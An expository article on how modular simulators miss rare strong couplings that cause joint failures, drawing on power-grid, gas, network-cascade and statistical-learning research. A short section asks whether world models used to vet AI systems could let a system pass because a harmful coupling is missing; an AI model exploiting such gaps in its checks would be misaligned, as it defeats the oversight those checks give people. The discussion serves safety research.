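# Rare strong couplings: how modular simulators can miss the joint failures that cause catastrophes

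## Modular simulators and the couplings they leave out

Engineers, economists and ecologists use simulators, computer programs that imitate a real system, to study events that would be too expensive or dangerous to try out. Different specialists usually understand different parts of a large system, so a common approach is to model each part separately and then connect the models. A component is a part that a simulator represents separately, such as a generator, a bank, a species or a vehicle. A coupling is the effect of one component's state on what another does next. Rare strong couplings are weak or absent nearly all the time and become strong only under uncommon conditions. Components that normally fail one at a time may then fail together, so a simulator that omits the coupling can match ordinary days closely while underestimating the probability of the worst ones.

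Gas and electricity networks, for example, depend on each other. Gas-fired power stations burn fuel delivered by pipeline, and the wells and processing plants that supply the pipeline run on electricity. Suppose a gas company simulates the gas network and a grid operator simulates the power grid. Each can estimate how often its own system falls short, say one day in 100. This is a marginal probability, the probability that one component fails regardless of what the others do. The joint probability, that both fall short on the same day, cannot be calculated from the two marginal probabilities alone. It could be anything from zero, if the shortages never coincide, to one in 100, if they always do. Multiplying the marginals gives one in 10,000, which is correct only if a shortage in one system does not change the odds of a shortage in the other.

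### How the parts fit together

A modular simulator is assembled from component models that exchange only a fixed set of signals. Its most developed form in engineering is co-simulation, where each component model is a complete program with its own method of solving its equations. *Co-simulation*, a survey by Gomes, Thule and colleagues (2017), describes these programs as black boxes. Each team supplies the program for its part of the system, and can build it with its own tools "without having the coupled system in mind".

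The programs exchange data at set times, and each component runs by itself in between. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) write the exchange as u(tᵢ) = L y(tᵢ), where y lists all the components' outputs at time tᵢ, u lists all their inputs, and L is a matrix that records which output feeds which input.

In the gas and grid case, the grid model might send each power station's fuel demand to the gas model, which would return the amount of gas the pipeline can deliver. If nobody thought to add a signal for the electricity available at the wellhead, L has no entry for it. A blackout in the grid model then cannot stop a well in the gas model, even if the engineers simulate millions of days.

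Builders tend to decide early which signals the models will exchange. *Towards an Assisted Simulation Planning for Co-Simulation of Cyber-Physical Energy Systems* (2024) explains that under the Functional Mock-up Interface, a widely used industrial standard, each model comes in a package with a file that declares its inputs and outputs. According to *Distributed Co-Simulation of Maritime Systems and Operations* (2017), a modeller may even have to fix the maximum number of forces that can act on a component when building its model. Adding a coupling later can mean changing a model that belongs to another company.

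### Why people build this way

One reason is that data are scarce. Ten components that can each be working or failed have 1,024 joint states, so a full table of their behaviour needs 1,023 probabilities, and most of those states will never have been recorded. If each component depends on at most two others, 40 probabilities are enough. A factored model achieves this reduction by writing the probability of each joint state as a product of factors, each involving only a few components.

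Another reason to split up a model is limited computing power. Rogers (1976), in *Aggregation and Decomposition in Population Projection*, imagined a demographer projecting the population of 265 American metropolitan areas by age group. The full system would have overwhelmed the computers of the day, and modelling all the cities together would have been unnecessary because some groups of cities had only weak links with others. Computers have improved since, and splitting up a model does not always reduce the computing resources it needs. Running many simulators side by side can use a lot of processor time and memory, according to *Efficient Co-simulator Integration with Application to Smart Grids* (2026).

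Modular simulators also let people check a part once and reuse it. Sitorus and colleagues test collision-avoidance systems for ships, and they can swap one system for another by replacing a single package without changing the rest of the simulated ship. Suppliers like modularity too, because they can share a working model without revealing how it works. But Sitorus and colleagues warn that tests of single components give limited evidence about the whole, because a failure can arise from the interaction of subsystems that are all working correctly.

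### Near-decomposability

The classic justification for studying a system in parts comes from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Simon claimed that in such a system, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

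His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. In his illustrative table, heat flows between neighbouring cubicles in the same room at a rate of 100 per degree of difference, and through a wall between rooms at a rate of 1 or 2. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after several hours the temperatures have evened out within each room but still differ between rooms. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Once each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track the remaining changes.

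Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, had supplied the mathematics the year before. Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, restate the theorem for a Markov chain, a process that jumps between states with fixed probabilities. Let x(t) be the list of probabilities of being in each state at step t, and let P be the matrix of jump probabilities, so that x(t+1) = x(t)P. Split the states into two groups. P then has four blocks: P₁₁ and P₂₂ for jumps within a group, P₁₂ and P₂₁ for jumps between groups. Choose an acceptable error ε. If P is close enough to a matrix with zeros in the two cross blocks, within some small distance δ, there is a time T for which two approximations hold:

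- Up to T, one can ignore the cross blocks altogether. Group 1 evolves by P₁₁ alone and group 2 by P₂₂ alone, and the answer is within ε of the truth.
- After T, one number per group is enough, namely its total probability. The totals follow a two-by-two matrix, and the pattern inside each group keeps a fixed shape that only scales up or down.

The approximation can be very good. Yu and colleagues took a standard power-engineering test network, made of three copies of a smaller network joined by a few lines, and replaced one copy with a single aggregate. The rest of the network behaved almost as it did in the full simulation. When they cut the network in an arbitrary place instead, the reduced version was very inaccurate. Their method for finding the right cuts uses equations that match the real ones for small deviations from the synchronised state, as in a grid operating normally.

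The method depends on the weak links staying weak. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) ties its accuracy to the maximum coupling between groups. How small δ has to be also depends on the entries inside the groups, so, as Yu and colleagues point out, applying the theorem requires full knowledge of the dynamics. The theorem also assumes that the same P applies at every step. Suppose someone leaves a door between two rooms in Simon's building open one day a year, which raises the flow between them from 2 to 100. The average over the year is about 2.3. An engineer who measured only the average would judge the rooms nearly separate, which would be right on 364 days but wrong on the day the door is open, when they behave as one room. The engineer could make the theorem apply again by including "door open" in the state of the system, but only after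 thinking of the door.

Simon knew that the strength of a link can depend on conditions. He noted that one can treat the molecules of a thin gas as independent, but that their interactions matter more as the gas gets denser. He also granted that vanishingly few of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thought such systems were common in nature and gave examples from chemistry, economics and organisations. Even in these examples he had to make an exception for consumer spending, which has strong links to most of the economy. A blog post, *Simon on complexity* (2013), objects that he never came to terms with non-linearity, where effects are out of proportion to causes. The post is mostly about chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, but non-linearity also matters for couplings. In a non-linear system the strength of a link may change with the system's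 state, so a coefficient measured in calm conditions may be wrong in a crisis.

### Where the error enters

A simulator can be made of parts without assuming that the parts are independent. "Modular" describes how people assemble software, and "factored" describes how they write a probability distribution. Independence is a claim about the world, that the state of one component makes no difference to the odds for another. For a gas shortage G and a power shortage E, the factored form P(G and E) = P(G) × P(E given G) is true of any two events, however tightly linked. A modeler assumes independence only when replacing P(E given G) with P(E).

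Modular simulators can represent strong couplings too, if their builders include the right signals and let the effects of those signals vary. Gomes and colleagues name systems whose parts have changing dependencies as one of the subjects that co-simulation draws on. Conversely, one team writing a single program can assume independence throughout, for instance by drawing a separate random number for each generator's failure.

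The error comes from a link that is missing, like the electricity supply to the gas wells, or from one that the modellers have fixed at its usual strength. Studies that model gas and electricity together are a likely example of the second kind. *Simulating Arbitrage Optimization for Market Monitoring in Gas and Electricity Transmission Networks* (2026) reports that most of them treat gas-fired generators as passive elements that join the two networks through a heat-rate curve, a formula that converts electrical output into fuel burned. The formula may describe the turbine well, but it leaves out how companies that own large fleets of generators and trade in both markets behave, and those companies may act differently when fuel is scarce.

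Careful computation does not fix this. Gomes and colleagues distinguish accuracy, meaning that the program solves its equations correctly, from validity, meaning that the equations match the real system under stated assumptions. For example, Hooke's law says that a spring pulls back in proportion to its stretch, but this is valid only for small stretches. A program can solve the equation to ten decimal places and still be wrong about a spring that would have snapped. *An Empirical Survey on Co-simulation* (2019) similarly warns that connecting outputs to inputs does not by itself reproduce how the real subsystems affect one another.

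### Telling a rare strong coupling from other causes of disaster

The Texas blackouts of February 2021 show why the term needs a narrow meaning, because several kinds of problems occurred together. Extreme cold froze both gas wells and power stations. To prevent the grid from collapsing, its operator, ERCOT, ordered local utilities to cut off customers, and by the evening of February 15 the cuts had reached 20,000 megawatts. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US regulator, investigated with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops reliability standards for the grid. Most of the gas facilities they surveyed were not on the lists of customers protected from the cuts. Some lost power, so gas production fell further and gas-fired stations had less fuel. ERCOT had not anticipated this because it does not carry out the cuts itself, according to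 FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021).

On an ordinary day, the state of the grid has almost no effect on a gas well. The well always needs electricity, but the supply is steady, so records of normal operation would show little about what happens without it. The order to cut off customers was the switching condition, the state of the system in which a weak coupling becomes strong.

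It is uncertain how much damage this coupling did. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) reports that 60% of the gas-fired units with fuel problems had already failed or lost output by February 14, before any deliberate power cuts. Storm damage to power lines was also shutting down gas facilities, and the investigators could not separate its effects from those of the deliberate cuts. The planners had missed a real coupling, but the cold would have caused a severe shortage even without it.

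The cold itself was a common cause, an outside event that makes several components fail without any of them affecting another. A simulator could reproduce its effect by feeding the same weather into both models, without coupling them. A cascade is a sequence of failures in which earlier ones cause later ones. It may spread through couplings that are strong every day, which a modeller has had plenty of chances to measure. A rare strong coupling does not always produce a long sequence; it may make only two components fail.

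Some rare events happen inside one component. FERC and NERC found that 81% of the freeze-related generator outages in Texas and the neighbouring states occurred at temperatures above the unit's stated design limit. A model that used those limits would have been wrong about individual power stations, and adding couplings would not have corrected the error.

### World models and the vetting of AI

Vetting an AI system here means checking it, before or during use, by running or analysing it inside a world model, which predicts what the system's actions will do to its surroundings. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes learned world models that developers use to try out an AI system's behaviour in simulation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers prove a system's safety relative to a world model. A system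 could pass either kind of check because the world model lacked the coupling through which the system's actions would do harm.

Do the world models used or proposed for vetting AI systems assign too little probability to joint failures because they omit some couplings or fix them at their everyday strength? If so, could anyone find out before such a failure happens?

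## How weakly linked parts become strongly linked

In Texas, the state of the grid began to affect gas production once the grid's operator ordered power cuts. Other weak couplings become strong under different switching conditions. Four kinds are common in infrastructure and markets:

- A quantity crosses a limit and a protective device acts. If a power line carries too much current, an automatic switch disconnects it and its power shifts to other lines. Automatic disconnections spread the Iberian blackout of April 2025.
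- A shared resource or buffer runs out. Communication equipment in substations has backup batteries, so a short power cut does not affect it, but a long one can shut it down.
- Many actors follow the same rule at once. One fund that sells assets to repay a loan barely moves the price, but when many funds must sell together, the falling price forces others to sell too. Robotaxis running the same software stopped across San Francisco during a power cut.
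- A new path opens between systems. Two grids that normally run apart can pass failures to each other once their operators close a switch between them to share power in an emergency.

When a power line disconnects, its power spreads over every parallel route, so the next line to overload may be far away. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) reports that many successive failures in the 1996 blackout in the western United States were hundreds of miles apart. *Human Initiated Cascading Failures in Societal Infrastructures* points out that people can also link infrastructures that have no physical connection, by changing their demand for a service.

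### Why ordinary days show almost nothing

One can write the strength of a coupling as a function of the state of the system. Let s stand for the conditions on a given day, such as the temperature, the load on the grid and the charge left in the batteries. The coupling from component A to component B is then

k(s) = P(B fails, given that A fails, in state s) − P(B fails, given that A works, in state s).

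Comparing days with the same s avoids mistaking a common cause for a coupling. For a rare strong coupling, k(s) is close to zero in almost every state and large in a few.

Suppose that k(s) is 0.9 on one day in 1,000 and zero on all the others, so its average is 0.0009. An analyst can learn what A's failure does only from days on which A fails. If A fails one day in 100, ten years of records contain about 37 such days. If A's failures are independent of the switching condition, there is a 96% chance that k(s) was zero on all 37, in which case the analyst would estimate the average as zero.

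Experiments on ordinary days have the same problem. Adding 5% to the load on a line with 20% to spare will not trip its protective switch, however often an engineer repeats the test. In practice, the switching condition often also makes A more likely to fail, as the cold did in Texas. The records are then more likely to include a day with strong coupling, but the coupling is also more dangerous because it is strong when A is likely to fail.

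### The branching model

In a system with many components, a coupling that becomes strong can start a cascade. The simplest description of how it spreads is the branching model, which biologists also use for family trees and epidemics. Each failure causes a random number of further failures, m on average. One initial failure therefore leads to an average of m failures in the next generation, m² in the one after that, and so on. For m below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

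1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m).

This gives 2 failures for m = 0.5, 10 for m = 0.9 and 100 for m = 0.99. As m approaches 1, small changes in m have large effects on the total. If m is above 1, a cascade has some chance of continuing until it runs out of components.

The averages don't show how unequal the cascades are. Suppose the number of failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, the standard distribution for counts of independent events. The probability that a cascade has exactly n failures is then e^(−mn)(mn)^(n−1)/n!. For large n this is roughly proportional to n^(−3/2) e^(−n/c), where c = 1/(m − 1 − ln m) is a cut-off size. Well below the cut-off, the probability falls as a fixed power of the size, which is called a power law. Beyond the cut-off it falls exponentially, which is much faster. The cut-off is about 2 failures for m = 0.3 and about 770 for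 m = 0.95. At m = 1 there is no cut-off, and the chance of more than n failures is about 0.8/√n, or 8% for 100 failures and 0.8% for 10,000.

Now let m depend on the state of the system. Suppose each day begins with one failure, and m is 0.3 on 99% of days and 0.95 on the other 1%. The average m is 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.3065. The table compares the real system with a model that uses this average every day.

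| | m | Average number of failures | Chance of more than 50 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm day | 0.3 | 1.43 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Stressed day | 0.95 | 20 | 7.2% |
| Real system, all days | 0.3 or 0.95 | 1.61 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Model with average m | 0.3065 | 1.44 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ |

The real chance of more than 50 failures in a day is about 7 in 10,000, so a cascade that large happens about once every four years. The averaged model predicts one about every 20 billion years. Its probability is more than five billion times too low, even though it uses exactly the right average m. Its average cascade size is only about 11% too low, so an engineer who checked that figure might well accept the model.

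### Loading and the strength of interactions

Changes in load are one reason m might vary from day to day in a power grid. *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004) uses a Poisson branching process to approximate cascades that depend on how heavily a system is loaded. *A Loading-Dependent Model of Probabilistic Cascading Failure* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2005) presents the more detailed model behind this approximation.

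Their example has 1,000 identical components. Each starts with a random load between some minimum and 1, and fails if its load exceeds 1. A disturbance adds 0.0004 to every load, and each failure then adds another 0.0004 to the load of every other component. To represent a busier grid, they raised the minimum load, which raised the average.

In this example, a failure always passes on the same amount of load, but as the average load rises, more components are close enough to their limit for an extra 0.0004 to push them over. At an average load of 0.5, an early failure pushes an average of 0.4 other components over the limit. That average rises to one at a load of 0.8 and to two at 0.9. These averages correspond to m.

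At an average load of 0.6, the probability of a large cascade fell roughly exponentially with its size. At 0.8, the sizes followed a power law over part of their range, with an exponent of about −1.4, close to the −1.5 of the branching model. At 0.9, there was a 14% chance that nothing failed and an 80% chance that all 1,000 components failed. Cascades in between were mostly impossible, because the surviving components get closer to their limits as others fail. After 400 failures, each further failure would push about six more components over their limits.

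The model leaves out the differences between components, the fact that a failure affects some components much more than others, and the time between failures. Dobson and colleagues call it much too simple to be a realistic picture of a blackout, but they find some support for it in North American records, where blackout sizes follow a power law with an exponent between −1 and −2. They also give physical reasons why interactions would strengthen with load. When a heavily loaded line fails, there is more power to redistribute, the other lines have less spare capacity to carry it, and the operators have fewer options.

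At very low loads, by contrast, failures in the model are nearly independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives roughly the right probability of joint failure. An engineer who tested the independence assumption on a lightly loaded grid would find that it held.

### Threshold cascades

In the branching model each failure acts by itself, but often the effect of one failure depends on how many others have already happened. A factory may manage without one of its suppliers but not without two. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) studies a rule of this kind, in which each component in a network fails once a certain fraction of its neighbours have failed. Watts also meant the rule to apply to people, so "failing" could mean adopting a fashion or joining a riot.

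In many of the simulations the threshold was 18%, so a component with five neighbours fails as soon as one of them (20%) does. A component with six neighbours survives one failure but not two. The coupling from each of the six to the component is therefore zero until another of them has failed, after which the neighbour's failure makes the component fail. Someone who tested the six neighbours one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them affects the component.

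A single failure can set off a giant cascade only if a connected group of components, each vulnerable to a single failed neighbour, reaches across the network. Once this group has failed, sturdier components can fail too, because many of them now have several failed neighbours.

Watts found that giant cascades become possible in two ways. In networks with few links, a lack of connections limits the spread, and near the point where giant cascades first appear, cascade sizes follow a power law with the same exponent as the branching model. In networks with many links, most components have too many neighbours for one neighbour's failure to make them fail. Nearly all cascades stop immediately, but a very few reach almost the whole network, and hardly any stop in between. With 1,000 components and an average of 6.14 neighbours, only one of 1,000 trial shocks caused a giant cascade, and nothing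 distinguished that shock from the others beforehand.

The difference affects how much people can learn from small accidents. If cascade sizes follow a power law, an analyst can count small and medium cascades and extrapolate to large ones. Densely linked networks have no medium cascades, and their small ones make the system look very stable. Watts did not have enough data to tell which real systems belong to which type. The model also used random networks, unlike real ones.

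### Networks that depend on each other

Whole networks can depend on each other. Power stations, for example, need communications for control, and communication equipment needs electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, paired each component of one random network with a component of another. In their model, a component works only if its partner works and it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network. They removed some components at random and followed the damage back and forth between the networks until it stopped.

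For networks with an average of four links per component, a single network keeps a main cluster until 75% of its components are gone, and the cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing. The paired networks collapse when random failures have removed only 39%. At that point, the share of components still working drops abruptly from 31% to almost zero.

*Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?* (Son, Grassberger and Paczuski, 2011) gives a short derivation of the sudden drop. Let z be the average number of links that remain after the initial damage, and let S be the fraction of the remaining components that belong to the working cluster. In a single network, a component belongs if at least one of its neighbours does, which leads to S = 1 − e^(−zS). In the paired networks, it must meet this condition in both networks, so S = (1 − e^(−zS))². When S is small, the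 right-hand side is about zS for one network and z²S² for two. A single network can therefore have an arbitrarily small working cluster as z gets close to 1. In the paired networks, a small cluster cannot sustain itself because z²S² is less than S. The smallest possible cluster contains 51% of the remaining components, and it disappears when z falls below 2.4554.

A single network with a few very well-connected hubs is known to resist random failures better than one in which all components have similar numbers of links. Buldyrev and colleagues found the opposite in paired networks, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected partner in the other.

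Partners in this model always depend completely on each other, so their dependence is not itself a rare strong coupling. But one more failure has little effect while the networks are mostly intact and an enormous effect near the point of collapse.

### Do real networks collapse so abruptly?

Son and colleagues objected that the result depends on the shape of the networks. They repeated the exercise on square and cubic lattices, where links join only near neighbours, and found that the paired lattices collapsed gradually, even more so than a single lattice. Near the critical point, the size of the main cluster is proportional to the distance from that point raised to a power β, where β = 0 means a sudden jump and a larger β means a smoother decline. On the square lattice, they measured a β of 0.172 for the paired networks and 0.139 for a single one. Son and colleagues suggested that real infrastructure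 might behave more like a lattice than like a random network, since power lines and roads also tend to join nearby places.

*Percolation in real interdependent networks* (Radicchi, 2015) shows that, for networks with known maps, the outcome depends mainly on how well the links that both networks share hold the system together. A shared link connects two components in both networks at once, so the two networks behave more like a single one. Networks of human proteins and of the nerve cells of a worm, *C. elegans*, collapsed gradually, although in most cases the shared links made up less than 10% of the total. The paired route networks of large US airlines collapsed suddenly, but the drop was smaller than in random networks because the major airports had links in both. *Percolation Theories for Quantum Networks* (2023) reports that an abrupt collapse also becomes gradual as the coupling between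 two networks weakens and they depend only partly on each other.

Physicists have since produced the abrupt version in a laboratory, using two layers of disordered superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance when cold enough. Each layer by itself loses this ability gradually as it warms. When heat can pass between the layers, both lose it suddenly and at the same temperature, as *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (2023) describes. The coupling depends on the state of the material. A grain gives off almost no heat while it is superconducting. Once it develops resistance, it heats up and can cause grains in the other layer to develop resistance too, according to *Multilayer network science* (2025).

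The distance over which components depend on each other explains much of the disagreement. Yadid, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks*, simulated superconductors in which heat travelled different distances. The superconducting transition was gradual at short distances, began at a weak spot and spread at intermediate distances, and was abrupt everywhere at long distances. Each component in Son and colleagues' lattices depends on a partner in the same place, which is the shortest distance possible. Yadid and colleagues also found that heat weakens as it travels further, so long-range coupling can make the superconducting state more stable. Simpler network models don't show this effect because they give every dependency the same strength, regardless of its length.

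For power grids there is a further objection, which is that power does not spread in the way these models assume. Korkali and colleagues simulated the flow of electricity through a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and coupled it to a communication network that operators use to stop cascades. They tried three versions of the coupling:

- Power equipment shuts down as soon as its communication link fails. More coupling made the grid more fragile.
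- Communications never fail, because their batteries always work. More coupling made the grid more robust.
- Communication equipment is more likely to fail the more power its area has lost, because batteries run down. More coupling still made the grid more robust, though less so than with perfect batteries.

The first version is closest to Buldyrev and colleagues' model. Korkali and colleagues consider this version unrealistic because engineers design grids to avoid it. They also question the standard example, the Italian blackout of September 2003, in which power and communication failures supposedly fed each other until the whole country lost power. In their reading, communication failures prolonged the blackout by delaying repairs but did not make it spread further.

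### When links reduce the risk

A link can also protect the systems it joins. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) studied this with a sandpile model in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*. Grains of sand, representing load, fall on random components of a network. When a component has as many grains as it has links, it topples and sends one grain to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. They simulated two networks of 2,000 components, each with three links inside its own network, and gave each component a probability p of having a link to the other network.

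As p rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of a given network fell by 70%. Most cascades are small, so the other network could usually absorb the extra load. Beyond 0.075 the chance rose again, because load returned more easily and cascades that started in the other network crossed over more often. The added links also let the system hold more sand, which fed larger cascades.

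The best number of links for one network was not the best for both together. The largest cascades in the combined system grew as Brummitt and colleagues added links, mainly because of the extra sand. When they rerouted existing links instead of adding new ones, the largest cascades hardly grew. The best p also differed between networks of unequal capacity. When one network had three internal links per component and the other had four, the best p was about 0.05 for the first and about 0.3 for the second.

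The sandpile model does not follow the laws of electric circuits, so these numbers do not apply directly to real grids. However, Brummitt and colleagues found the same protective effect when they ran the model on maps of two linked grids in the southeastern United States. Because of this effect, leaving out a coupling can make a simulation overestimate some risks and underestimate others. An engineer who simulated one of the sandpile networks by itself would overestimate its chance of a large cascade about threefold, compared with the same network at the best level of linkage, and would miss all cascades that start in the neighbouring network and cross over.

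## Why assuming independence understates joint failure

Two components are enough to show how large the error can be. Suppose each has a probability of 0.001 of failing on any given day, and normally neither affects the other. With probability 0.0001, however, a switching condition arises and both fail. The true probability of joint failure is

0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001² ≈ 0.000101,

or about 101 in a million. The switching condition accounts for 100 of the 101.

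An engineer who studied each component separately would find a marginal probability of failure of 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0011. If the failures were independent, the probability of joint failure would be the product of the two marginals, about 1.2 in a million. The true frequency is about 83 times the simulator's estimate, a factor called the underestimation ratio. Joint failures happen about once every 27 years, but the independent model predicts one every 2,300 years.

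The arithmetic is the same whether the condition causes both failures directly or causes one failure, which then causes the other through a coupling. We cannot tell which happened by counting joint failures.

Making the components more reliable increases the ratio. If engineers cut the everyday failure probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 but leave the switching condition in place, the product of the marginals falls to 0.04 in a million. The true probability falls only from 101 to 100 in a million, so the ratio rises from 83 to about 2,500.

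The understatement grows much larger with more components. If the same switching condition makes ten components fail, the true probability that all ten fail on the same day is still about 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the ten marginal probabilities gives about 2.6 × 10⁻³⁰, which is effectively zero. The independent model also slightly overstates the chance of small failures. It gives a 1.09% chance that at least one of the ten fails on a given day, compared with a true figure of 1.01%, because it spreads the same number of failures over more days.

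### Why a good fit does not reveal the error

The table helps show whether fitting the model to data would reveal the error. It gives the average number of days of each kind in 10,000 days of records, or about 27 years, for the two-component system.

| | True system | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Only A fails | 9.99 | 10.99 |
| Only B fails | 9.99 | 10.99 |
| Neither fails | 9,979.01 | 9,978.01 |

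The independent model gets each component's failure rate exactly right, and each row is off by only one day. There is also a 36% chance that 10,000 days of records contain no joint failure.

Mutual information measures how much two components reveal about each other. Brenner and Sontag (2013), in *SparsityBoost*, give the standard formula, which for two components is

I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) ln[ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

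where the sum runs over the four rows of the table. Each term compares the true probability of a row with the probability under independence. In the example, the "both fail" row contributes 0.000447, the two rows with one failure contribute −0.000190 together, and the "neither" row contributes 0.000100. The total is about 0.00036 nats per record, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

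A common measure of a model's fit is log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. The independent model has a log loss of about 0.0172 nats per day. Adding the coupling lowers it by only 2%, even though the coupling changes the probability of joint failure 83-fold.

### How an algorithm drops the link

Many factored models are built by algorithms that choose which links to include. One example is a Bayesian network, a graph in which each component's probabilities depend only on the components with arrows pointing to it. Adding an arrow never worsens the fit to past data, so an algorithm that maximized only fit would link every pair of components. To prevent this, the widely used Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts a penalty of ½ ln N for each parameter, where N is the number of records. The independent model of two components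 has two parameters and the linked model has three, so the algorithm adds the link only if it improves the fit by more than ½ ln N.

*On the Number of Samples Needed to Learn the Correct Structure* (Zuk, Margel and Domany, 2012) shows that dropping a link lowers the log-likelihood, the log of the probability the model gives the data, by the number of records times the mutual information. With 10,000 records, the expected gain from keeping the link is 10,000 × 0.00036, or about 3.6. The penalty is ½ ln 10,000, or about 4.6, so the algorithm leaves the link out. With 100,000 records, the gain is about 36 and the penalty is 5.8, so the algorithm keeps it. The gain equals the penalty at about 13,300 records, or 36 years of daily data.

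The figure of 3.6 assumes that the frequencies in the records match the true probabilities, but real frequencies vary from one data set to another. With 10,000 records, the algorithm usually keeps the link only if there are at least two joint failures, and it will drop the link in roughly seven data sets out of ten. The calculation also assumes that the records are independent and that the chance of the switching condition is constant. Weather and financial stress tend to last for days or weeks. If the switching condition does too, 27 years of records will contain fewer separate episodes than the calculation assumes, and may well contain none.

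Zuk and colleagues prove that with enough data the BIC finds the right network. Their proof requires every conditional probability in the network to stay some distance away from 0 and 1, and the number of records needed grows as that distance shrinks or as the weakest link carries less information. A rare strong coupling increases the number needed in both ways, because it involves probabilities close to 0 or 1 and carries little information on average. Even with common events, small samples led to missing links. In a test network of four variables, with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8, Zuk and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 records, the BIC was more likely to choose a network with no links at all than one with an unnecessary link. They also assumed that the computer could score every possible network, which is impossible for large systems, so practical algorithms may need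 more data.

The number of links an algorithm finds in real data can depend heavily on the sample size. *Learning Bayesian networks from demographic and health survey data* (2019) ran several algorithms on up to 259,627 records. Two were still adding links after 150,000 records, though the extra links did not seem to improve the score. Three others found fewer links as the sample grew beyond about 25,000 records, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

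### Would a smaller penalty help?

Zuk and colleagues suggest that a penalty below ½ ln N might reduce errors in small samples. *Bayesian Information Criterion for Censored Survival Models* similarly proposes basing the penalty on the number of events instead of the number of observations in medical and engineering studies where most subjects have not died or failed by the end. In the two-component example, each component fails about 11 times in 10,000 days, so the penalty would be ½ ln 11, or 1.2. The expected gain of 3.6 exceeds this, and even a single joint failure would normally be enough to keep the link.

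The drawback is false links. Brenner and Sontag note that estimates of mutual information from a finite sample tend to be too high, so independent components can look connected. Suppose a system has 1,000 independent components, each with a daily failure probability of 0.0011. Over 10,000 days, about 6,000 of the 499,500 pairs will fail together at least once by coincidence. A penalty of 1.2 would allow links between most of those 6,000 pairs. A penalty of 4.6 would exclude nearly all of these false links, but also many real links that had caused only one joint failure.

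Brenner and Sontag try to improve the choice of links by adding a reward to the score for leaving out a link when a statistical test indicates that it does not exist. The test checks whether the data are compatible with a mutual information of at least η, a threshold that the user sets. Their guarantee holds if η is below the strength of the weakest real link, which in the example means below 0.00036. With a higher threshold, the score could reward leaving out a real link.

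None of these penalties accounts for the harm a missed link would cause. They treat an error about a harmless coincidence the same as an error about a blackout. Programs that learn world models from data can miss rare interactions for the same reason if their training rewards only average accuracy.

### Tail dependence

So far each component has either worked or failed. Many simulators predict quantities instead, such as the load on a line or the loss on a loan, and a disaster occurs when several of them are extreme at once. Tail dependence is the chance that one quantity is extreme given that another is, in the limit of ever rarer extremes:

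λ = lim P(X is in its top fraction q, given that Y is in its top fraction q), as q → 0.

If X and Y are independent, this chance is q itself, so λ is zero. If λ is 0.25, then however extreme the event, when it happens in X it also happens in Y one time in four.

A copula is what remains of a joint distribution after replacing each quantity with its percentile rank. It describes how the quantities depend on each other, regardless of how each behaves by itself. This separation suits a modular approach. Malevergne and Sornette, in *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, recommend copulas partly because analysts can first estimate each asset's marginal distribution with standard methods, then choose the dependence. But there are infinitely many copulas, and all of them fit the same marginals.

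The Gaussian copula takes its pattern of dependence from the bell-shaped normal distribution and needs only one number per pair, the correlation ρ. For any ρ below 1 its tail dependence is zero. The Student-t copula starts from the same correlated normal variables but divides all of them by one shared random number. When that number happens to be close to zero, they can all become extreme together, so it works a little like a switching condition. A parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, controls how often this happens, with small values of ν making it more frequent. The tail dependence is

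λ = 2 × P( T > √[(ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)] ),

where T follows Student's t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the square root is 1.29 and λ is about 0.25.

The next table gives the chance that X exceeds a threshold when Y does, with ρ = 0.5 for both copulas.

| Probability of exceeding the threshold | Independent | Gaussian | Student-t, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 13% | 29% |
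| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.4% | 26% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0.4% | 25% |

If the true copula were Student-t, an analyst who used a Gaussian copula would underestimate the probability of joint extremes about twofold at the 1-in-100 level and nearly sixtyfold at the 1-in-a-million level. Even so, the Gaussian copula makes joint extremes at the 1-in-a-million level thousands of times more likely than independence does. As Malevergne and Sornette stress, zero tail dependence does not mean that extremes are independent.

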